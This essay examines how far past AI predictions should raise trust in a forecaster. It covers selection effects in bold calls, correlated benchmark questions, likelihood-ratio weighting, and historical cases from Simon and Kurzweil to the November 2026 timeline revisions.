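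A simple version of the model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and anything above 2 counts as extreme, which happens 2.3% of the time. Each forecaster sees a signal, which is the outcome plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the signal's variance is error, so the best forecast is half the signal. The careful forecaster says that, while the overreacting one just repeats the signal. A third forecaster is better informed. Her signal's error is only a third as large, and she also makes the best use of it. In 10,000 forecasts each, they would do about this well:

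| Forecaster | Extreme predictions | Correct ones | Share correct | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 61% | 0.71 |
| Overreacting | 786 | 145 | 18% | 1.00 |
| Better informed | 175 | 137 | 78% | 0.32 |

The overreacting forecaster makes ten times as many correct extreme predictions as the careful one, even though their information is equally good. If the two types are equally common, about ten of every eleven correct extreme predictions will come from people who overreact.

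Denrell and Fang's conclusion holds if forecasters differ mainly in temperament, but the third row shows a case where it fails. If forecasters all handle evidence carefully and differ mainly in how good their evidence is, a correct extreme prediction points to the better-informed forecaster by about ten to one. Someone who sees only the hits can't tell which situation he is in, because the hit counts, 145 and 137, are nearly the same. He could tell from the false alarms, since the overreacting forecaster has 641 and the better-informed one has 38.

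The effect also weakens when the outcome isn't rare. If "extreme" meant anything above 0.5, which happens 31% of the time, the careful forecaster would predict an extreme outcome 24% of the time and the overreacting one 36%. This matters for AI because progress on some benchmarks has beaten most people's expectations several years running. A person who predicted those results may have overreacted to the evidence, or everyone else may have started from a poor idea of what was normal.

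### Evidence from the laboratory and from Wall Street

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts. Denrell (2013) told the Harvard Business Review, in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that people in the experiments whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors. He thought personality, including a tolerance for risk, led people to make such bets.

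The Wall Street Journal asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. Fang and Denrell analysed seven consecutive surveys and found that the economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

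One of the forecasters, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys. Fang, quoted in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, explains that forecasters who "overreact to signals" are more likely to make such calls.

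According to a hostile review on the markets blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and their measure of extreme forecasting had a correlation of 0.53 with an economist's average error. The reviewer objected that the data covered only the three years from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that people who often stray far from the consensus will naturally have large errors.

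The second objection partly restates the paper's point, but the first is a real weakness. Three years of inflation and interest rates contain few independent surprises. The 20% threshold is also low. If the average forecast for an interest rate is 1%, a forecast of 1.25% counts as extreme, which is hardly comparable to predicting that AGI will arrive a decade earlier than most experts expect. The model is a better reason for caution about bold AI forecasters than the Wall Street data.

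Denrell doesn't think all success is luck. He contrasts trading stocks with running the 100 metres at the Olympics, where nobody gets to the final by accident. He also thought well of Nate Silver, who correctly forecast all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election, because Silver was mostly saying what others were saying, but more precisely.

Forecasting tournaments provide the clearest evidence of lasting skill, and they record misses as well as hits. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *Superforecasting*, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back to average.

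### Judging forecasts by what they predicted

Even a complete archive of forecasts will mislead a reader who opens it only after something dramatic has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating three forecasters. The first makes the best possible use of the available information, the second always predicts the long-run average, and the third, an "extremist", adds 2.5 to the first one's forecast. The table gives their average errors.

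| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but wins if the evaluator looks only at the highest outcomes. The same problem affects some tests of AI weather models. Some researchers have compared the models only on days when extreme weather occurred. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that this rewards a model for predicting extremes too often.

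The remedy is to group forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why with the example of a small dealer that sells ten luxury cars in a day. That was probably its best day in a decade, and even an excellent forecast would have been too low, so judging forecasts only on the best days is unfair. A fair test takes all the days with a forecast of two cars and checks whether sales averaged two.

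For AGI, it is better to start with everyone who at some point gave at least an even chance to AGI, or to some other dramatic development in AI, within a few years, not just the people who turned out to be right about 2027. A reader can then use the share of those forecasts that came true to judge how much to trust the next one of the same kind.

### One thousand commentators

To see how much one correct prediction tells us about skill when skilled forecasters are rare, suppose that 50 of 1,000 commentators are skilled. Each skilled commentator has a 40% chance of predicting a surprising event, and each of the other 950 has a 5% chance.

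When the event happens, about 20 of the 50 skilled commentators (40%) and 47.5 of the 950 others (5%) will have predicted it. Of the 67.5 who were right, about 30% are skilled, compared with 5% of the original group. A reader who picks one of the successful commentators will still probably pick a lucky one.

Suppose a second, unrelated surprising event happens, and 8 of the 20 skilled commentators and 2.4 of the 47.5 lucky ones call it as well. The skilled share rises to 8 out of 10.4, or 77%.

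But suppose the second event has the same cause as the first, so that anyone who predicted one would also predict the other. Then all 67.5 are right again, and the skilled share is still 30%. In an intermediate case, where 70% of the skilled commentators and half of the lucky ones predict the second event, the share rises only to 37%.

Denrell told the Harvard Business Review that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. In this example, that holds if the two successes share a cause, but not if they are independent.

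The answer also depends heavily on how many people were skilled to begin with. If only 5 of the 1,000 were skilled, just 4% of those with one success would be skilled. Nobody knows how many AI commentators are skilled, and even counting the commentators is hard. Someone who looks back in 2028 for predictions of AGI in 2027 will easily find the famous ones, but not the thousands of forum posts and conference talks that named other years.

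### One cause behind many AI predictions

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament all depended on how fast language models improved, and most other AI questions resolved so far also depend largely on the pace of progress. Someone who guessed in 2021 that AI would advance much faster than most people expected could have got many of them right from that guess alone.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information such a record contains. If *n* results all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are therefore worth 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are worth only 2.0, so extra benchmarks on a scorecard soon add almost no information.

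This limits the blame that sceptics deserve as well as the credit that optimists deserve. A forecaster who expected slow progress and missed on ten benchmarks has made only one or two mistakes about AI.

Predictions are better evidence of skill when a general belief in fast progress would have got them wrong, as it would have on folding laundry and public concern about AI. Predictions about how progress will happen are also useful. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that models would improve by working longer before answering, and he could have been wrong about that even if AI had advanced just as quickly.

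An early success can also make later ones easier by bringing a forecaster attention, money and contacts inside the AI companies. The later successes may then be real but weak evidence about whether the first was luck. That may not matter much to a reader who only wants good forecasts from now on, because a forecaster whose first success was luck can still be worth listening to if they now have excellent sources.

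### The record of early AI predictions

People made confident predictions about AI almost as soon as the field existed. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of its founders, and his collaborator Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years later. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Two years later, Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

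These quotations appear in almost every history of AI, usually as a warning, but their fame also reflects a selection effect. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares six early public statements with the British computer scientist Donald Michie's survey of 63 researchers in the early 1970s. The researchers were more pessimistic than the public statements and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. The comparison is rough, because Michie's survey seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years. Still, Simon and Minsky may be poor guides to what their colleagues believed.

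The critics became famous as well. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, two of which are attacks on AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Leaving the optimists' successes out of the history would be as misleading as leaving out their failures.

#### Kurzweil's list

Ray Kurzweil is a better test case than Simon or Minsky because he published long lists of dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong found that about half of the predictions for 2009 were right, which he thought was good for a ten-year forecast. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be correct, counted only 10–20% of them as right.

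Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them, 34 of whom returned grades. They judged 24% of the statements true or weakly true and 65% false or weakly false. Half of all the grades were "false" rather than "weakly false". Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. For instance, the volunteers unanimously judged false his prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. His prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue received the best average grade.

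Some readers suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen and wrong only about when. Many of his predictions for 2009 seemed to have come true by 2019, which fits two theories. He might be ten years early about everything, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. His predictions for 2019 would come true in 2029 under the first theory and in 2039 under the second.

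Neither correction seems to work for AI. In that book Kurzweil also gave 2029 as the date for a computer passing the Turing test, which the two theories would move to 2039 and 2059. Yet by 2026 AI could already converse fluently on almost any subject, so his original date looks much better than either later one, although his bet with Kapor is still open. His wrong predictions about virtual reality are a good reason to distrust his certainty, but they were a poor guide to the direction or size of his error about AI.

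Kurzweil fits a more general pattern. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of old technology predictions, finds that futurists were usually much better than educated opinion at foreseeing what would become possible, but were often too optimistic about dates and had little idea of the social consequences. To avoid choosing futurists by their results, the programmer Dan Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to check. The list still isn't neutral, because one memorable success can make a futurist well known.

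#### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assembled 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. It found that the experts contradicted one another, and reported that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. People cited the second finding as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the subject.

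It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same name, explained that a misunderstanding had arisen over what his codes for the data meant. Grace could find the error only because the two had published their data.

The finding that experts disagree still holds. If one expert predicts AGI in 2030 and another predicts it in 2100, at least one of them is wrong by 35 years or more. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that a set of predictions can be informative even if most of them are far off.

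Optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and people are more likely to publish a prediction if the date is near. In the same article, AI Impacts guessed that the first of these selection effects moved the median predicted date earlier by around two decades, and the second by less than one decade.

That correction was reasonable in 2015, but anyone who has applied it mechanically to AI since then has probably done badly. In the comparisons of forecasters on identical questions, the largest recent errors about AI's abilities, especially in mathematics, came from expecting too little. The old failures are still evidence that clever, well-informed people can be decades too early, but they don't show that people who expect AGI soon are wrong now.

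#### The Extropians

The Extropians were an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s. Members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, and by 1996 they had discussed much of what people now say about AI and human extinction. In 1995 seven of them, including the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, made predictions that the writer Maxwell Tabarrok later reviewed. His *A double feature on the Extropians* links to that review and to a history of the group's forum. The predictions went so badly that even a defender of AI forecasters has cited them as a warning.

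### Matthews's case for trusting the early believers

That defender is Dylan Matthews, who now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2015, as a journalist at Vox, he attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He was dismayed that many people there were worrying about AI instead of global poverty, and wrote an article saying so.

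Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews calls that an obvious mistake. The people he met included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who became responsible for the personality of its model Claude. Before OpenAI existed or anyone had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they were open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and change society. Matthews had assumed that if they were right, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be reacting too. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it.

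Matthews therefore trusts this community "much, much more" than before, and he gives newer evidence. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and when Matthews wrote, the total was on track to reach $650–700 billion.

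Matthews met these people in 2015 and wrote down his opinion of them then, so the argument avoids a flaw in most stories about prophets, which choose people because they turned out to be right. These people also disagreed with almost everyone, so their success distinguishes them from other commentators far more than Marcus's correct prediction of no AGI in 2025 distinguishes him.

However, the misses count too, and the result depends heavily on the starting date. This circle's record looks superb from 2015, but a record starting in 1995 includes the Extropians. Two prominent Extropians, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, later helped persuade the people at that conference to worry about AI, and Matthews himself mentions the group as a case of such speculation going badly wrong. He also names the attendees whose careers flourished, but doesn't say how many others made similar bets that came to nothing.

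The group's correct prediction was also fairly general. Matthews says that its members held very different views about AI's dangers but were united in taking the possibility of rapid progress seriously. That insight was valuable in 2015, but it counts as one big success, and many of the later ones followed from it. Someone can have been right that AI would matter enormously and still have no special ability to predict whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2035.

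Matthews's own conclusion is modest enough that most of these problems don't undermine it. He still doubts predictions of 30% annual economic growth and of robot factories in the desert, but he no longer dismisses them without hearing the argument. An early record like this one is a strong reason to listen to forecasters, but it is a much weaker reason to adopt their dates for AGI.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

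The most detailed argument about which past predictions should count concerns Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should be wary of adopting Yudkowsky's probabilities. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention, but that his record was at best fairly mixed and that he tended to express dramatic views too confidently.

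The table lists some of the items in dispute and what can be said on each side.

| Yudkowsky's view | For counting it | Against counting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction | A confident, dramatic claim about a new technology | It isn't about AI, and he was only about twenty |
| His own team would build AGI before 2010 | A missed date for AGI itself | He was hardly older |
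| AI would advance in a sudden jump, in one place, without much computing power | It was central to his view of the danger | Whether there will be a jump is still open |
| AI would be hugely important | He said so long before most people | It says little about his probabilities |

Garfinkel's critics objected most to the third item. One commenter complained that listing it beside two clear misses made it look equally settled, when many researchers still expected a jump. The same commenter thought that Hanson, who had debated the question with Yudkowsky, deserved to lose more points than Yudkowsky did. But the commenter also thought both men had done far better than the baseline, because they recognised the importance of AI so early. Yudkowsky's claim about computing power looks mistaken now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, but a later jump could still prove him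 right about the rest.

Others thought the essay conflated two questions, because a person can be an unusually good source of ideas without being a good source of probabilities. One commenter concluded that readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give his view of the world considerable weight, rather than turn to cautious, better-calibrated people who say little that is new.

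Garfinkel later wrote in a comment under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

A rule chosen in advance could have prevented much of this quarrel. One such rule is "count every dated or confident claim about what AI will be able to do, whatever the forecaster's age at the time". It would exclude nanotechnology but include the promise of AGI before 2010 and Yudkowsky's later odds on olympiad gold, which were better than Christiano's. A reader interested in his general tendency to overconfidence could reasonably choose a broader rule that includes nanotechnology.

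Both sides could be right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of a series of neglected possibilities, everyone else gives each one 5%, and 45% of them come true. The forecaster's average log score is −1.31, much worse than the −0.69 he would get by saying 50% every time, but still slightly better than everyone else's −1.38. A reader who cut each 90% to 45% would score −0.69, better than either. But to know that 45% is the right figure, the reader would need a full list of the possibilities that never happened.

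## Deciding how much weight an early record earns

Suppose a forecaster who foresaw much of the recent progress in AI gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and another with a weaker record gives it 5%. A reader who can't judge their arguments directly has to combine the two numbers, and should give some extra weight to the forecaster with the better record.

### The weighting rule

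The reader starts with prior weights, which reflect how far each forecaster deserved trust before any questions resolved. The record then changes the ratio between the weights:

new ratio of weights = prior ratio × (likelihood ratio)^*k*

The exponent *k* is 1 if the resolved questions were independent and less than 1 if they were correlated.

With equal weights, the combined forecast is 27.5%, halfway between 50% and 5%. If the early forecaster gave the actual outcomes three times the probability that the other forecaster did, the weights become 75% and 25%, and the combined forecast is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 5%, or 38.75%. If the questions overlapped so much that *k* should be one half, the ratio falls from 3 to the square root of 3, about 1.73, and the combined forecast is about 33.5%.

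| Ratio after allowing for correlation | Weight on the early forecaster | Combined forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 1.73 | 63% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 38.75% |
| 10 | 91% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 97% | 48.5% |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 adds 11 points, while raising it from 10 to 30 adds less than 3. It is therefore worth finding out whether a record deserves a ratio of 1 or 3, but there is little point in arguing over 10 or 30.

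Prior weights can matter as much as the record. If the early forecaster was one of a large crowd who had named many different years, a reader might start by giving that forecaster a quarter of the other's weight. A record that favors the early forecaster by a ratio of 3 then brings the weights to 3:4 and the combined forecast to 24%, which is lower than equal weights would give with no record. The reader should choose the prior weights without looking at the resolved questions, or the same successes will count twice.

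The formula for correlated results, by which ten overlapping questions can be worth fewer than two independent ones, also gives a value for *k*. For *n* questions with a correlation of *r*, *k* = 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), so three questions with a correlation of 0.5 give *k* = 0.5. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the experts' combined ratio over the superforecasters was about 65. A correlation of 0.5 gives *k* = 0.4 and reduces that ratio to 5.3, while a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 3.1. Nobody has measured the correlation properly, but it must be high.

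### What would justify a ratio of ten

A single question can be enough to distinguish forecasters if they disagreed sharply about it. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and he calls his own estimate "woefully off". A forecaster who had given that outcome 70% would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in their favor. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 93/30, or about 3, in Todd's favor.

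Hardly anyone earned that ratio. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for this milestone was about 2054. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". A scorer needs a probability to reward a prediction like Schmidt's. Reading it as 60% would give a ratio of 8.6 over Todd, and 90% would give 12.9.

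A forecaster can also build up a large ratio from several smaller successes, but only if the questions are different enough. Four independent questions with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 16. But if the questions have a correlation of 0.5, four of them give only 3.0 and a hundred give 3.9, and the ratio stays below 4 however many are added. To reach 10 with questions this correlated, the forecaster would need a ratio of at least about 3.2 on the typical question, for example by repeatedly giving 64% to outcomes that happened and that the rival gave 20%.

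Questions on unrelated subjects are therefore far more useful than extra benchmarks. There would be a strong case for a ratio of 10 if a forecaster had, over several years, given better probabilities than the same rival on questions about mathematics, AI revenue, robotics and public opinion that somebody else had chosen. Surveys have found people with short timelines no more accurate about the near future than people with long ones, so the ratio has to be based on a forecaster's own record, not on having short timelines.

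### Whether skill lasts

Weighting people by their records makes sense only if skill lasts. The best evidence that it does comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first superforecasters. It found a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. If a forecaster was one standard deviation better than average last year, the best guess is that they will be about 0.65 standard deviations better this year, losing roughly a third of their lead.

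Tetlock has also described how to use such records in a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation. One important technique was to give the best individual forecasters extra weight. Another was to make the group's average more extreme, so that a consensus of about 66% becomes something higher. The second technique is risky for AGI forecasts because it works when people have different information that points the same way, and people who forecast AGI mostly read the same benchmark results and METR reports.

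Most of the project's forecasts were also made only one to six months ahead (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). Someone who predicted in 2021 that AGI would come in 2027 was forecasting about ten times as far ahead.

#### Forecasts over 25 years

One study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants gave the probability that each of a list of countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and that various borders would change or regions break away.

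| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Brier score, other participants | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Others' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 45% | 27% |

Experts on nuclear weapons forecast clearly better than well-educated people from other fields and raised fewer false alarms, but experts on borders had no advantage. Accuracy also declined more slowly over time on nuclear weapons, where the experts did better from the start. This gives some support for trusting an early lead.

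The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. They suggest that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because building a bomb depends on well-understood science, while borders depend on politics.

If that explanation is right, a good record in AI should carry over better to the parts of an AGI forecast that are largely about engineering, such as how much computing power companies will have and how it will affect benchmark scores, than to political questions, such as whether governments will slow AI down. A person who was right about scaling may have no special insight into what governments will do.

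The study also shows that a better record sometimes can't settle a long-range question. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other participants gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but the likelihood ratio in their favor is only 0.89/0.82, or 1.09. If somebody had, the ratio would have been 1.6 in favor of the other participants. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate over the first 25 years doesn't help anyone choose a number for the whole century.

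#### How little other evidence there is

Luke Muehlhauser looked for more evidence about long-range forecasts for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how far to rely on them. He found large collections of old forecasts but could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check whether the forecasts came true.

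He commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work he thought unusually transparent, but its results were also hard to learn from. So there is little evidence either way on whether long-range forecasting can work. He points out that people usually argue about it by listing a few famous successes or failures.

#### What carries over to AGI dates

In December 2026, the end of 2027 is only about 13 months away, roughly twice the longest period that Good Judgment Project forecasts usually covered. The evidence that skill lasts from year to year is therefore more relevant to a forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 than to one for 2045. Stating exact probabilities, starting from how often similar things happen, and revising when the evidence changes should also help.

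A superforecaster's advantage is less likely to carry over to AGI forecasts. Most tournament questions concerned familiar kinds of events, such as elections, that have historical base rates, but AGI has never happened before. Superforecasters have also done worse than AI experts on several questions about AI, so a record on AI questions should count for more than a better record on elections.

The study of nuclear weapons and borders suggests combining forecasts simply for dates decades away. A sophisticated method did best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average did slightly better at 25. A reader who wants a probability for AGI by 2050 will probably lose little accuracy by averaging the forecasts of a varied group of careful forecasters without weighting them by record.

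### From benchmarks to AGI

The weighting rule applied the early forecaster's ratio to the whole forecast, which is too generous if the record tested only part of the argument. Benchmark results mostly test whether AI will keep improving at tasks such as coding and research, not whether those skills will lead to general ability.

Suppose the early forecaster's 50% comes from an 80% chance that AI will take over AI research in time, and a 62.5% chance that general ability will follow before the deadline if it does. The other forecaster's 5% comes from 50% and 10%. If the ratio of 3 comes only from questions about coding and research, the reader should use it only for the chance that AI takes over research:

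| | AI takes over research | General ability follows | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early forecaster | 80% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Other forecaster | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Equal weights on each step | 65% | 36.25% | 23.6% |
| Ratio of 3 on research only | 72.5% | 36.25% | 26.3% |

The record now raises the answer by less than 3 points instead of 11. Most of the disagreement between these two forecasters is about whether general ability will follow, and a record on coding benchmarks provides little evidence about that. Equal weights give 23.6% here instead of 27.5% because the calculation averages each step separately, and so ignores that the same forecaster is optimistic about both.

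Wiblin gives reasons to doubt that success at coding will carry over to everything else. Computers can check whether code works, so companies can train models on huge numbers of attempts and reward the successful ones. Much other work can't be checked this way. Coding is also only one part of AI research, and researchers spend a shrinking share of their time on it. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company can let the model retry the middle third, but it still needs people to do the last third.

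On the other hand, some evidence now suggests that benchmark success can lead to real ability. Todd forecast only 7% partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having original ideas. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Wiblin describes a similar surprise in coding. In the autumn of 2025 many people thought AI agents would need a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, before they could do serious work. By December programmers were giving them whole projects, although as far as Wiblin could tell none of the supposed obstacles had been reduced.

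Forecasters who had said that more computing power and training would be enough deserve credit for that, which is more than predicting a score. But mathematics and coding both provide unusually clear feedback. Correctly predicting when AI would be able to run a profitable café or organise a large wedding would be much better evidence for the rest of the argument.

### Questions to ask of a record

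A likelihood ratio leaves out some of what matters about a forecaster, and for many forecasters nobody can calculate one. Five questions help in deciding how far to trust a record.

**Did the forecaster state probabilities?** If not, a record that looks impressive only under a generous guess at them deserves little extra weight.

**Were the reasons right as well as the result?** Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the regime had only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it did. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so they get identical scores, even though the first understood the weapons programme better and the second the regime. Similarly,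 two people may have predicted AGI in 2027, one because of computing power and the other because AI would automate research. If AGI does arrive that year, only one of those reasons may be correct.

An early record earns more weight if the forecaster has published the misses too, as Todd has. He reports that three of his formal AI forecasts fell within the ranges he had given and that two were much too slow. He also explains one of his mistakes. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as the natural continuation of a rise from 2% to 4%, but low benchmark scores tend to grow by a constant factor, so the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%. This explanation is more useful than a list of successes because readers can check whether he has stopped making the mistake.

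One consideration is whether the forecaster updated promptly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he said they were transforming his profession. He deserves credit for changing his mind quickly and publicly. But such a large change in two months also suggests that his estimate of a decade was much too confident, which is a reason to treat his next long-range estimate with some caution.

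**Does the forecaster gain from being believed?** Company leaders who predict AGI soon may attract investors, and people who work on AI safety may attract donors. Well-known sceptics have an audience that expects scepticism. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, but they matter most for claims that nobody can score yet. Scoring is the best protection against them, because a proper scoring rule uses only the forecast and the outcome.

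### The changes of mind in November 2026

Over about two weeks in November 2026, several respected people moved sharply towards expecting AGI soon. The best known is Paul Christiano, who in 2022 had expected fairly smooth progress. He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

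In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%, and said that what had been a hypothetical risk at some future time was now a severe risk in the next 6 to 12 months. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he attributed his change of view to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

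Christiano's general picture of AI has changed much less than the dates he forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. So his earlier record on how AI would develop may still deserve credit, even if his record on speed deserves less.

Others moved their dates earlier at about the same time, including Patel and the AI Futures Project. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, said that recent events had already been shortening his timelines and that Christiano's interview shortened them further.

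Some people did not change their minds, or changed them only partly. Tadepalli still doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027, and Mowshowitz writes that there are many sceptics. They attract less attention because a change of mind makes a better story. The headline of Croxton (2026), which covered the new forecasts for the American news site Defense One, begins *'I was seriously wrong'*.

The number of people who changed their forecasts is weak evidence by itself, because they were mostly reacting to the same things. Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project both relied heavily on METR's report, and Christiano relied on it in part. Häggström gave considerable weight to Christiano's words because of Christiano's standing. A reader who has already updated on METR's report and then updates again for each person it convinced is counting the same report several times.

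#### The case for those who were early

The people who expected fast progress did so when that view was unpopular, and Matthews points out that some staked their careers on it. They also argued that progress would speed up because AI would do more and more of the research, and METR's report is the strongest evidence so far that this is happening.

Even so, the early forecasters often predicted slower progress than occurred. *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given the recent speed-up less than a 4% chance. But a likelihood ratio only compares forecasters with one another. If the early forecasters gave fast progress a 4% chance and everyone else gave it 1%, the ratio would still favor the early forecasters 4 to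 1, even though both groups thought fast progress was unlikely.

The main worry is that someone who has expected an intelligence explosion for years will see one in any ambiguous result. METR's evidence is ambiguous in places, so an early believer's agreement with it is not very surprising.

#### The case for those who changed their minds

When someone who expected slow progress changes their mind, the reader learns something about the evidence. Suppose their probability that AGI is near rises from 5% to 33%. Their odds have gone from 1:19 to 1:2, so they must have thought the new evidence about 9.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. A reader who started at 10% can use that judgement without adopting the other person's starting point. Multiplying the reader's odds of 1:9 by 9.5 gives about 51%. If the reader suspects some overreaction, using the square root of 9.5 gives about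 26%. An early believer who stayed at 50% doesn't give the reader such a measurement.

Christiano also has no obvious commercial reason to say what he did. He wants AI developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. However, he runs a safety research organisation, which may benefit if people think the danger is close.

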